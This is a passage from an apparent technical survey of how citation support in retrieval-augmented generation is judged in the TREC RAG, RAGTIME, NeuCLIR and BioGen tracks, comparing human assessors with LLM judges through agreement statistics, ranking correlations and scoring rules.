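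When the assessor and GPT-4o agree on a pair, a third judge agrees with both or with neither, so GPT-4o can gain an advantage only where they disagree. They disagreed on 44 percent of pairs, and GPT-4o's 20-point advantage on those pairs comes to about 9 points over all pairs. That advantage is real, but much smaller than it appears from the contrast between 0.29 and −0.03.

The third set of judgments also came from only one person, who was lenient. In the sample of disagreements, this person chose "full support" for half of the pairs, while the assessors chose "no support" for 47 percent and both models chose "partial support" for about half. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, so a lenient third judge would tend to agree with it even if strictness were purely a matter of taste, and a strict one might have agreed with the assessors.

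Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is little evidence that either model judges support correctly, because two models that follow the same prompt and share much of their training data may well make the same mistakes. Llama's kappas with GPT-4o were 0.60 and 0.46 on the two sets of topics, but its kappas with the assessors were negative.

Some of the assessors' labels in the published examples were plain errors. One answer stated that Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance age-appropriate, but the assessor chose "no support". In another case, the assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about when Swift started dating Harry Styles, although the passage contained no such information. Thakur and colleagues think that assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes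 relied on what they already knew about the topic. Both explanations are plausible, given that each topic had 300 pairs to judge.

GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes chose "full support" because it missed unsupported information at the end of a sentence. It also tended to choose "partial support" when the passage was about the right subject but supported nothing in the sentence. This error may explain many of the pairs in the largest group of disagreements. It is serious in a test of citations because a cited passage is nearly always about the right subject.

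Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be "a reliable alternative" for judging support. They also describe the results as evidence of "widely divergent opinions", which is the safer conclusion. As with the nuggets, they report no pairs labeled by two NIST assessors, so nobody knows how often the assessors would have disagreed with each other. A few hundred randomly chosen pairs, each labeled by two people, would have measured this better than the 537 disagreements did.

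### When almost every statement has support

The 2024 labels were spread across all three grades, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement. In a test of better systems, nearly every pair may deserve the same label, which would make kappa hard to interpret.

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *ragR*. They built software in the programming language R to evaluate RAG systems and compared its automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, with two human annotators, who followed written rules and worked independently. The annotators checked whether the retrieved text supported each of 30 statements from the reference answers to questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One found support for all 30 and the other for 29, so they agreed on 96.7 percent of the statements, but kappa was 0.

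Kappa is exactly 0 whenever one annotator uses a single label and the other uses both. Here, the first annotator always chooses "supported" and the second chooses it 96.7 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.967 + 0 × 0.033 = 0.967. Observed agreement is also 0.967, which is no higher than chance.

Rehman and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, if π is the average share of items that the judges call supported, then:

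chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

In the *Alice* example, π is 0.983, so chance agreement is only 0.033 and AC1 is 0.966. For the 2024 RAG labels, the three-grade version of AC1 is 0.35, almost the same as the kappa of 0.33, which confirms that uneven labels did not cause the low agreement.

AC1 doesn't solve the problem, however, because it can be high even when a judge fails to find unsupported statements. In the same study, generated answers to a second set of questions about a UNESCO policy brief yielded 175 statements. The two annotators agreed on 95.4 percent of them, with an AC1 of 0.948 and a kappa of 0.615. GPT-4o mini agreed with the annotators on 93.1 percent, with an AC1 of 0.926 but a kappa of −0.01. The annotators mostly flagged the same few statements as unsupported, while the model flagged others.

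Kappa is the more useful measure here. A judge that calls everything supported would agree with people on most statements from a good system, but would find none of the unsupported ones. A validation study should therefore report how often the model rejects the statements that people reject, and it needs enough of those statements to estimate that rate reliably. A random sample from a good system may contain only a few.

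### The 2025 round

The 2025 track used the longer requests described earlier, but kept the same grades, scores and first-citation rule. NIST's assessors judged support on 17 topics. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe the agreement between the two rankings as high and call the model "a reliable surrogate" for comparing runs. Calculating tau for weighted recall from both judges' scores for the 55 runs in their tables gives about 0.84, which means the judges ordered about 8% of run pairs differently. This tau is slightly lower than the from-scratch result in 2024, which came from a different model and easier topics. Upadhyay and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed on individual labels.

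The model again gave higher scores than the assessors did. Recall was higher for all 55 runs, with an average of 0.55 compared with 0.42, but the size of the difference varied greatly between runs. The assessors gave lg_nt_q4d12l3_c and rag25_qwen3_20_ag similar recall, at 0.48 and 0.46, while the model gave them 0.79 and 0.51.

These differences can reverse the result of a developer's experiment. The WING-II team tested whether rewriting its generated answers would improve their citations. According to the team's abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), rewriting raised weighted precision from 0.578 to 0.690 when assessors judged support. When GPT-OSS 120B was the judge, precision fell slightly, from 0.783 to 0.772. A team that relied on the automatic judge would have concluded that rewriting did not improve support. A tau of 0.84 across all the runs does not rule this out, because a developer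 usually compares two similar systems.

The same team also submitted the run with the highest support score but the lowest nugget score. For that run, the team joined pieces of retrieved text and then rewrote the result. Staying close to the sources makes support easy to achieve, much as copying did for the answer engines of 2023.

A system can also raise its score by making fewer specific claims. In the track's example for the request about sports and society, one answer sentence says that the impact of sports on society has many sides, then lists the four that the request mentioned. The sentence is labeled fully supported by its cited passage, which covers scholarships, racial integration and business. A more specific sentence about Jackie Robinson and continuing racial inequality gets only partial support from the same passage, even though it gives the reader more information.

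The labels from both rounds apply to specific generated sentences, so they can't score a new answer system, but they can test a new judge on the same sentences and passages. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) offers the 2024 support labels for download. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for automatic judges from the 2025 runs of three TREC tracks. They keep the human scores secret so that language models can't learn them in training. TREC Auto-Judge, a full track based on this work, accepted entries until October 14, 2026.

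### Why rankings can be stable when labels are not

The 2024 numbers help explain how judges who disagree on 44 percent of the labels can still produce similar rankings. With full, partial and no support scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, GPT-4o's label was on average 0.11 higher than the assessor's. The difference on a single pair varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

Each run had about 150 labeled pairs. If the disagreements were independent of each other, averaging over 150 pairs would reduce their random part to 0.39 / √150, or about 0.03. Averaging would not remove the mean difference of 0.11, which comes from the judge being more lenient, but a difference that is the same for every run doesn't change the ranking. Excluding webis-manual, the runs' weighted precision ranged from 0.13 to 0.79 according to the assessors. This spread is so much larger than 0.03 that the ranking can stay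 largely the same even if many labels are wrong.

This is the same pattern that Voorhees found for relevance, and it has the same limits. With 44 runs spanning 66 points, neighboring runs are typically one or two points apart, which is less than the random error. The judges can therefore agree on which runs are good or bad without agreeing on which is best. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally lenient toward every run. In 2024, GPT-4o's precision score exceeded the assessors' by less than 1 point for one run and by 19 points for another, far more variation than random error would produce. Something about how a system writes or cites must affect the two judges differently. Rankings stay stable only if these effects are small compared with the real differences between systems.

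That condition doesn't always hold. Farzi and colleagues ranked the runs of another 2025 track, RAGTIME, by the share of sentences whose citations all supported them. They used Llama 3.1 as the judge and compared their ranking with the official one, which was based on the closely related Llama 3.3. Tau was only 0.465, so the two rankings put more than a quarter of the pairs of runs in opposite order. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the model version and in how the labels were combined.

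A stable ranking is also not evidence that the scores are correct. If one judge gives three systems support rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent and another gives them 60, 40 and 20 percent, tau is 1 even though the judges differ by 20 points on every system.

In the 2024 from-scratch condition, the assessors labeled 35 percent of first citations as giving no support to their sentences, while GPT-4o labeled 18 percent that way. Both judged the same answers and passages using the same definitions. The high tau between the judges does not show which figure is more accurate. The third person's judgments do not settle it either, because that person judged only disagreements and was more lenient than both the assessors and GPT-4o.

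Correcting the model's rate by a fixed amount would not be reliable either, because the model was more generous than the assessors in both years, but by very different amounts for different runs. In other tasks, models have been stricter than people. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) compares three methods of giving a language model the rules it needs to rewrite text. On 40 queries, people and an automatic judge ranked the methods in the same order, but one method scored 65.0 from people and 47.5 from the judge.

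Even when two judges' average scores are close, the judges can disagree on many individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, had people and GPT-5.4 rate how well the retrieved text supported the chatbot's answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.632 and 1.667, but kappa was only 0.40, with partial credit for near misses. The differences in ratings happened to cancel out in the averages, but they might not for a chatbot that makes different kinds of mistakes.

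A support rate is therefore meaningful only together with the judge and the rules that produced it. Estimating how often readers can rely on a system's citations would require human labels for a random sample of those citations, with at least two people judging each. The RAG track did not collect its labels that way, so its scores are best read as comparisons between runs from the same year.

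## Pooling cited documents in the RAGTIME track, 2025

The RAG track scored nuggets and support separately. In RAGTIME, the track on reports from multilingual news, a report earns credit for a nugget only if the citations support the sentence containing it. RAGTIME also pools the cited documents. NIST's assessors read the documents that the submitted reports cited and wrote the nuggets from what they found. TREC has always built its test collections for search in much the same way.

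### The ARGUE framework

The scoring rules come from ARGUE, a framework described in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024). An assessor writes a report request, which explains who wants the report and what it should cover. The assessor also writes a list of nuggets, which are questions with their acceptable answers, and lists the documents that contain each answer. The assessor then judges the report sentence by sentence.

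| Sentence | Effect on precision |
|---|---|
| Cites a document that doesn't support it | Lowers it |
| Has support and answers a nugget question | Raises it |
| Has support but answers no nugget question | None |
| Has no citation and needs none | None |
| Needs a citation but has none | Lowers it, but only the first time the claim appears |
| States that the documents contain no answer | Raises it if a nugget confirms this, otherwise lowers it |

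Introductions, background taken from the request and summaries of cited sentences need no citation. Accurate sentences that match no nugget have no effect because Mayfield and colleagues treat the nugget list as one assessor's opinion, and another assessor might have included those facts. The two main scores are:

precision = sentences that earn credit / (all sentences − sentences with no effect)

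recall = nuggets reported with a valid citation / all nuggets

The example is a 16-sentence report for a Hollywood journalist on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each became the highest-grossing film. Five sentences answer nugget questions and cite suitable documents. Two more are accurate but match no nugget, and the other nine have no citation. Precision excludes these 11 sentences, so it is 5 / (16 − 11) = 1. The five remaining sentences cover three of the five nuggets, so recall is 0.6. The report doesn't give the years when *Avatar* first took the record and when it won it back.

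A precision of 1 is generous for a report with nine uncited sentences. In their audit, Liu and colleagues counted every uncited claim as unsupported, which would give this report a precision of 7/16, or 0.44. One of the nine sentences, about the studio re-releasing *Avengers: Endgame* with extra content, also seems to break ARGUE's own rule because it comes before any cited sentence with that claim. Counting it as a missing citation would lower precision to 5/6.

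The lists of documents make the nuggets stricter than those of the RAG track. Seven documents in the example give 2019 as the year *Avengers: Endgame* took the record, but only one gives the date as July 20. A report that states the exact date has to cite that document.

These lists bring back the problem of unread documents. If the assessor has linked the answer "330 meters" only to the news report about the Eiffel Tower's antenna, a later system gets no credit for citing an encyclopedia page that gives the same height but that the assessor hasn't read. Mayfield and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend finding as many of the supporting documents as possible, for example by pooling those that participants cite.

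### The NeuCLIR pilot

TREC first used ARGUE in a 2024 pilot, which Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*. Systems wrote English reports from news in Chinese, Persian or Russian. Four teams submitted 51 runs, and assessors scored 20 or 21 requests per language, with about 14 nuggets per request. When the assessors matched sentences to nuggets, they didn't know which sentences had citations.

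The best run had support for 84 percent of its sentences in Chinese, 92 percent in Persian and 87 percent in Russian. No run covered half of the nuggets.

The pilot also measured how much the nugget lists left out, by having assessors flag sentences that stated a crucial fact missing from the list. The average report from Chinese sources contained about 2.8 of the 13.7 listed nuggets, plus 1.6 supported sentences with crucial facts that weren't listed. The lists may have missed about a third of the important, supported information in these reports. Reports from Persian sources averaged 1.9 such sentences, and reports from Russian sources averaged 0.6. These gaps affected systems that took part in the evaluation, and they could affect a later system more if it finds different documents.

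Relevance judgments would have been a poor substitute for reading the documents again. Assessors found nugget answers in 1,802 documents that also had relevance labels, but only 39 percent of those labels were "relevant". The relevance labels and the nugget answers still gave similar results for whole runs. The share of a run's citations that pointed to relevant documents, calculated separately from each, correlated at 0.9.

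### RAGTIME's four phases

RAGTIME replaced the pilot in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about four million news articles, divided equally among Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In one request, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants a report on theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. Systems had to write two versions of each report, one of at most 2,000 characters and one of at most 10,000. Thirteen teams, including the organizers, submitted 61 report runs. Assessors covered 34 requests and scored only the short reports, because judging the long ones would have cost too much.

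In the first phase, NIST built a pool of documents for each subject from the top three documents cited for each sentence of the generated reports and the top three from each retrieval run, which returned only a ranked list. Assessors who could read a document's language graded its relevance, marked each useful fact where it first appeared and translated it into English. In the second phase, an assessor chose the questions that a good report should answer and turned the facts into nuggets, an average of 16 per request. In an earlier trial, a language model wrote the nuggets from the marked passages and produced an average of 146 per request.

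In the third phase, assessors judged whether each cited document fully, partly or not at all supported its sentence. In the fourth, they compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 contained at least one. RAGTIME then calculated two scores:

sentence support = supported sentences / all sentences in the report

nugget coverage = nuggets found in supported sentences / all nuggets

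RAGTIME therefore gives credit for a nugget based on the support judgment, whichever document is cited. This solves the problem of the unread encyclopedia page, but someone has to judge every new citation.

The pool included most of the cited documents, since most teams averaged fewer than two citations per sentence. A version of the overview in NIST's proceedings, also by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, describes the pool as containing all cited documents. Assessors probably also read further down the retrieval lists than the three-document rule suggests. In the runs from three of the four groups that submitted such lists, at least 94 percent of the top 20 documents had labels.

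Drawing nuggets from the pool should reduce the gaps found in the pilot, where assessors drafted their questions before seeing any reports. But the pool still depends on what the participants' searches found. Runs from the same team cited similar documents, so the 61 runs amounted to far fewer independent searches. NIST also allowed requests with many relevant documents and didn't try to find all of those documents.

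### One answer under three scoring rules

RAGTIME counts a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it alone. The 2023 audit of answer engines considered all of a sentence's citations together, and the RAG track judged only the first. Suppose a system writes this answer about the Eiffel Tower:

1. "The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, is 330 meters tall." It cites the news report for the height and a history of the World's Fair for the year.
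2. "A new antenna made it taller in March 2022." It cites the news report, which fully supports the sentence.
3. "It has a wrought-iron frame." It cites nothing.

| Rule | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average of all three | Average of the cited two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| First citation only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Every citation alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

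The answer scores between 0.33 and 1 depending on the rule, even though all three rules use the same judgments of each document. If the system added the article about the Las Vegas replica as a second citation for sentence 2, the RAGTIME score would fall to zero, but the other two scores would not change. If the system instead split sentence 1 into two sentences with one citation each, the whole answer would score 0.75 under all three rules. The RAGTIME rule therefore favors short sentences that cite a single source.

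Lawrie and colleagues explain that a label of partial support doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support, so two partial labels can't be added together. This is hard to fix because NIST sent documents to assessors who could read the language, so different assessors might judge the Russian and Arabic sources for the same sentence. Systems in the track are supposed to combine information across languages, but not adding partial labels together penalizes sentences that do.

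It also penalizes sentences with many citations. If each citation had a 60 percent chance of fully supporting its sentence, independently of the others, a sentence with one citation would pass 60 percent of the time and a sentence with three only 22 percent. The runs from Central South University averaged more than three citations per sentence and had some of the lowest support scores, from 0.04 to 0.13. Their citations may also have been poor, but the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

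The published definition of sentence support divides by all the sentences in the report, so, read literally, it counts an uncited sentence as unsupported. Under ARGUE, that depends first on whether the sentence needs a citation. It is unclear from the overview whether RAGTIME made that exception. The choice matters little for most teams, which averaged at least one citation per sentence. But short reports from Democritus University of Thrace averaged 5.8 sentences and 4.8 citations. Excluding one uncited sentence per report from the count would raise a typical support score for that team from 0.38 to about 0.46.

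### When a third of the labels are missing

The third phase required 25,032 support labels. Because of an error in distributing the work, assessors made only 17,071 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961. The overview at one point describes missing labels as rare, but they were 32 percent of the total. In NIST's *Runs* (2025), the files with the resulting judgments and scores are named "almost-human".

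Lawrie and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that assessors had labeled. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814, so close to a fifth of its labels disagreed with the assessors' labels. The organizers found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' labels by hand. If the same error rate applied to the missing pairs, about 1,500 of the labels supplied for them would be wrong, or 6 percent of all labels.

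They also calculated bounds by assuming that all the missing labels were positive, then that all were negative. Suppose System 1 writes ten sentences with one citation each. Assessors find support for four and no support for three, and the other three have no label. The system's support score must be between 0.4 and 0.7. System 2 has all ten labels, five of them positive, so it scores 0.5, and the missing labels determine which system scores higher.

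The table shows Kendall's tau between the ranking with GPT-5 Mini's labels and the rankings under the two assumptions.

| Assumption about missing labels | Tau, sentence support | Tau, nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| None supported | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Assuming that all the unlabeled citations supported their sentences would reverse the order of about 26 percent of the pairs of runs on sentence support, while assuming that none did would reverse about 5 percent. If every run had lost the same share of its labels, the first assumption would have raised each score by the same amount and changed the ranking much less. The missing labels must therefore have affected some runs more than others.

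Lawrie and colleagues conclude from the second row that GPT-5 Mini was very strict. But its test results don't fit that explanation well, because its nearly equal precision and recall mean that it accepted about as many pairs as the assessors did. The missing pairs may have been worse than the rest, perhaps because the error affected particular documents or languages, or the model may have behaved differently on them. The published results don't show which happened, but having people label a few hundred of the missing pairs would.

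Search evaluations normally make the negative assumption that unlabeled documents are irrelevant, which is usually reasonable because most documents in a large collection are irrelevant. The assumption is less reliable when a run contributed few documents to the pool. In RAGTIME's own retrieval task, only 22 to 42 percent of the top 20 documents in the runs from Democritus University of Thrace had labels, so some of their low scores may be due to missing labels.

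The assumption that unjudged items are negative is much harder to defend for citations. Systems are meant to cite documents that support their sentences, and in the 2024 RAG track assessors found at least partial support for 65 percent of first citations. Counting a missing label as a failure will therefore often be wrong. Another 2025 TREC track, DRAGUN, which tests systems that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy, also gave no credit for unjudged pairs. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) introduced an automatic judge for DRAGUN and gave it examples in which unjudged questions were labeled "very different". The track's treatment of missing labels thus became part of the judge's instructions for scoring later systems.

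### Automatic and human scores

A program that applied ARGUE reliably could evaluate future systems without new human labels. Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025) built Auto-ARGUE, in which a language model makes the judgments, and found good agreement with human rankings on the NeuCLIR pilot. Li and colleagues point out that this version was only partly automatic because people had written the nuggets.

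Auto-ARGUE also used human nuggets in RAGTIME, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Lawrie and colleagues compared its ranking of the short reports with the human ranking, which included GPT-5 Mini's labels. Tau was 0.66 for sentence support and 0.55 for nugget coverage, which means the two rankings ordered about 17% of pairs of runs differently for support and 23% for coverage. The agreement on support was clearly lower than in the RAG track, where tau was 0.84 to 0.89.

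A version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores was even lower, at 0.52 for support and 0.42 for coverage, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement.

The scores themselves differed much more than the rankings:

| Run | Support, automatic | Support, human | Coverage, automatic | Coverage, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
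| WueRAG_2025_08_22 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| extractive_rag | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| las_ag_round_robin | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| v3_surround_glm4 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Across the 46 multilingual runs with both scores, average support was 0.73 according to Auto-ARGUE and 0.41 according to the human labels with GPT-5 Mini's additions. Auto-ARGUE's score was higher for all but one run.

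Human assessment and the automatic method, Auto-ARGUE, put different multilingual runs first for coverage. The run las_ag_round_robin ranked first in the human assessment but 18th under Auto-ARGUE. Auto-ARGUE ranked hltime-gpt5.searcher first, but it came 15th in the human assessment. Both methods used the same nuggets, so the difference must come from how they matched nuggets to sentences or how they judged support.

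The track also reports F1, which combines support *S* and coverage *C* into one score:

F1 = 2 × S × C / (S + C)

For extractive_rag, the formula gives an F1 of 0.32 from the average human scores, but the overview lists 0.145. Averaging F1 over individual requests can lower it somewhat, but the human F1 scores of the other leading runs are also less than half of what the formula gives, while their automatic F1 scores are close to it. The calculation probably left out the factor of 2, which would not change the ranking but would make the human F1 scores too low.

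Only Auto-ARGUE scored the long reports. The highest coverage score it gave rose from 0.50 for short reports to 0.64 for long ones, which makes sense because a longer report can include more facts. The coverage ranking also changed, with a tau of 0.58 between the short-report and long-report rankings. Lawrie and colleagues suspect that some of this change is noise in the automatic judgments, since the tau is about as low as the one between Auto-ARGUE's rankings and people's.

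Auto-ARGUE's errors may not explain all of the low agreement, because its ranking is compared with one that depends on GPT-5 Mini's labels. Comparing Auto-ARGUE's labels with the assessors' on the 17,071 pairs that people judged would be a clearer test, but the overview doesn't report that comparison.

The same uncertainty may affect the contest that Tran and colleagues won with a tau of 0.56, because ACL's *Shared Task* used the human ranking of the RAGTIME reports as its target. If that ranking included the supplied labels, some of the automatic judges' apparent mistakes may come from the ranking itself.

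### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is close to solved for systems with reasonable checks, while coverage still needs work. Ten of the multilingual runs had automatic support scores of at least 0.90, which fits the claim about citation accuracy. But by the human scores, more than a third of the sentences in even the best run lacked full support.

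WueRAG is a good test because it included the kind of checks the overview recommends. According to the team's abstract in the NIST proceedings, the system had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a filter then removed sentences it couldn't verify. WueRAG's support score was 0.80 under Auto-ARGUE but only 0.53 in the human evaluation.

The conclusion may have been written before the human results were available. It also appears in the version in NIST's proceedings, which reports results from the last two phases but still states in one place that these phases "have yet to be undertaken".

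But the human scores may be too low. If GPT-5 Mini rejected nearly all the missing pairs, but those pairs were in fact supported as often as the others, average support would be about 0.41 / 0.68 = 0.60. The best run would rise from 0.64 to about 0.94, almost exactly its automatic score. These estimates are rough, especially for a single run, because the missing labels were not spread evenly.

The NeuCLIR pilot gives some independent support for the higher figure. Its best run had support scores between 0.84 and 0.92 using only human labels, so good systems can apparently cite accurately most of the time. However, the average NeuCLIR run from Chinese sources scored only about 0.51, and even the adjusted RAGTIME average is about 0.60. The claim is plausible for the best systems, but it is too early to make it about the field as a whole.

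Coverage is less uncertain, because the ranking changes less depending on whether every citation with a missing label is assumed to be good or bad. The highest human coverage score was 0.23. Some of the missing labels would raise it, but covering most of the nuggets in 2,000 characters was clearly difficult. A simple system from the organizers, extractive_rag, came second. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), it ran ten searches, took the top three documents from each, extracted facts and grouped them to remove duplicates.

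### What later systems can reuse

NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) provides the relevance judgments, and the support labels and nugget matches for each run. As in the RAG track, the nuggets can help score new reports, but the support labels are useful mainly for testing automatic judges.

The ACL contest has already tried this kind of reuse. In a second task, participants wrote new reports from the RAGTIME documents. The organizers planned to score these reports with Auto-ARGUE, using several language models to see how well their judgments agreed.

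To test whether the NeuCLIR search collections were reusable, Lawrie and colleagues removed each team's contributions from the pools in turn. The scores for the top 20 documents hardly changed. They report no such test for RAGTIME's nuggets, so, as with the RAG track's lists, it is uncertain whether the nuggets would be fair to a very different system.

According to the overview, the track plans to replace Arabic with Spanish and drop the English-only task in 2026. An earlier plan in NIST's proceedings kept both Arabic and the English-only task. The track is also adding a task in which systems list the questions that a report should answer, and assessors count how many match their own nuggets. This could show whether automatic nuggets can replace human ones.

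## Expert judgments of biomedical citations in the BioGen track

Assessors of medical citations need to know some medicine, just as RAGTIME's assessors needed to read Arabic, Chinese or Russian. One sentence in a sample answer about COVID-19 states that doctors may lower a patient's ferritin, a protein that stores iron, with "drugs that capture iron". The cited abstract describes iron chelation as a standard treatment for iron overload and proposes iron depletion as a new approach to COVID-19. Only a reader who knows that chelation drugs bind iron will see the connection. A clinician might still object that the abstract proposes the treatment, while the sentence suggests that doctors already use it.

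*Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first year of BioGen, which the US National Library of Medicine runs with two universities. Five teams submitted 30 runs on 65 questions. The public had sent 40 of the questions to the library, and the other 25 came from the collection behind SourceCheckup, the medical citation checker. Systems could cite up to three abstracts per sentence from a fixed copy of PubMed, the library's database of biomedical papers, containing 20.7 million abstracts.

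### Labels from clinicians

Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) published the judgments for the first 40 questions in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*. Clinicians working for Centaur Labs, a crowdsourcing company, judged 1,200 answers with 5,162 sentences and 8,111 citations. At least three people voted on each item, and the most common vote became the label. The last column of the table shows the average share of voters who chose the winning label.

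| Item | Label | Meaning | Votes for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Required | A complete answer needs it | 72% |
| Sentence | Borderline | Relevant, but not needed | 47% |
| Sentence | Unnecessary | Adds nothing the patient needs | 48% |
| Sentence | Inappropriate | Could harm the patient | 51% |
| Citation | Supports | Some sentence in the abstract agrees, and none contradicts | 82% |
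| Citation | Contradicts | Some sentence in the abstract disagrees | 68% |
| Citation | Neutral | On the subject, but settles nothing | 60% |
| Citation | Not relevant | On another subject | 100% |

The clinicians judged that 5,489 citations, or 68 percent, supported their claims. They had no label for partial support, and the instructions required fairly little for full support. TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* accept an abstract as support for the claim that pain medication works during recovery from a hip replacement because it calls opioids "the mainstay of perioperative pain control". That phrase describes what doctors used, not how well it worked. The assessors also saw only titles and abstracts, so they could label a citation neutral even if the body of the paper supported the claim.

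The 82 percent for supporting citations is the average share of votes that went to the winning label, which is a different measure from the 82 percent agreement among crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' audit of answer engines. If exactly three people voted on each item, an average of 82 percent would mean that 46 percent of the "supports" labels were unanimous and the rest were two to one. Any two voters would then have agreed only about 64 percent of the time. For contradictions, where the average is 68 percent, nearly all of the labels would have been two to one. The calculation changes with more voters per item, and some labels evidently won without a majority, since two of the averages are below 50 percent.

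These figures give no sign that clinicians judge citations more consistently than other people, but they don't rule it out, because no laypeople judged the same citations and the crowd workers in the earlier audit chose among fewer labels. Expertise might also make labels more accurate without making them more consistent. For instance, only one of three clinicians might notice that a study tested the wrong group of patients.

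### Silence and contradiction

BioGen uses three scores that distinguish an abstract that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't address it. A scale from full to no support treats both the same. Citation coverage is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation. The support rate is the share of citations that support their sentence, and the contradiction rate is the share that contradict it. In 2024, the highest coverage was 92 percent and the highest support rate was 80 percent. No run had a contradiction rate above about 6 percent.

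The 2025 round used 30 new questions and 26.8 million abstracts, and limited answers to 250 words. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* that teams submitted 63 runs for this task. The organizers chose 30 for expert assessment, but the experts finished only 17. Here are four of those:

| Run | Support rate | Contradiction rate | Relevant documents |
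|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam_bergen_llama-8b | 92.4% | 3.5% | 97.4% |
| hltbio-gpt5.searcher | 70.0% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| UDInfo task_b_output_reranker_sum | 69.1% | 1.4% | 88.5% |
| uniud run1 | 29.4% | 1.1% | 73.5% |

The two middle runs had almost the same support rate, but one cited abstracts that contradicted its sentences nearly four times as often as the other. The Amsterdam run had the highest support rate of all 17, yet almost half of its remaining citations contradicted their sentences. The uniud run rarely cited a contradicting abstract, but roughly 43 percent of its citations were to abstracts on the right subject that neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. Nearly three-quarters of the documents it cited were relevant, while fewer than a third of its citations supported their sentences.

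A contradiction label doesn't show which text is right, because a weak study can contradict a true sentence. The label also depends on small differences in wording. In the sample answer for 2025, one sentence begins "Most studies show" and links enlarged tonsils to malocclusion, a misaligned bite. The next sentence cites a study that found no such risk. That study contradicts the claim that enlarged tonsils raise the risk, but it is compatible with the claim that most studies found a link.

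The organizers also scored every run automatically with a program that uses Llama 3.3 to label each citation, which Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) describe in *BioACE*. According to Gupta and colleagues, its citation scores in 2025 were in line with the experts'. This is partly true for support. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the 17 runs is 0.75, so about one pair of runs in eight changes order, but the average support rate is 89 percent from the program and 63 percent from the experts. The rankings by contradiction rate are practically unrelated, with a tau of only 0.04. The experts found contradictions in 3.3 percent of citations on average, and the program in 1.2 percent. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the rates are so low, but the run with the highest rate according to the experts, 6.5 percent, had one of the lowest according to the program, 0.5 percent.

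### Making the sentence the topic

All of these labels apply to sentences that particular systems wrote, so the organizers can't use them to score next year's answers. Task A, the other task in 2025, avoids this problem by giving every system the same sentences. The organizers took 194 sentences from answers an expert wrote to the 40 public questions of 2024, along with the abstracts already known to support them. For each sentence, a system returns up to three new abstracts that support it and up to three that contradict it. Seven teams submitted 24 runs.

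This task is again document retrieval, with the answer sentence as the topic. Milios and others at Dalhousie University, for example, turned the questions and answer sentences into search queries, some for supporting evidence and some for contradicting evidence. Because the sentence and the abstract stay the same, evaluators can reuse one judgment to score every system that returns that abstract, including systems built later.

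Suppose the fixed sentence is "Enlarged tonsils make a misaligned bite more likely." Systems 1 and 2 contribute to the pool, and experts judge everything the two systems return. System 3 arrives a year later.

| Abstract | Expert label | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the link in schoolchildren | Supports | Support | Support | – |
| B: finds the link in clinic patients | Supports | – | Support | Support |
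| C: finds that tonsil size is not a risk factor | Contradicts | – | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| D: explains what tonsils do | Neutral | Support | – | – |
| E: finds the link in teenagers | None | – | – | Support |

The experts make four judgments for five returned abstracts, because both systems found A. System 1 has a precision of 1/2 for support, and System 2 has a precision of 1 for both support and contradiction. System 3 gets credit for B and C without any new work. Only E is a problem, for the same reason as in any pool. If it counts as wrong, System 3's precision for support is 1/2. BioGen's definition leaves it out:

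precision = returned abstracts labeled as supporting / returned abstracts with a label

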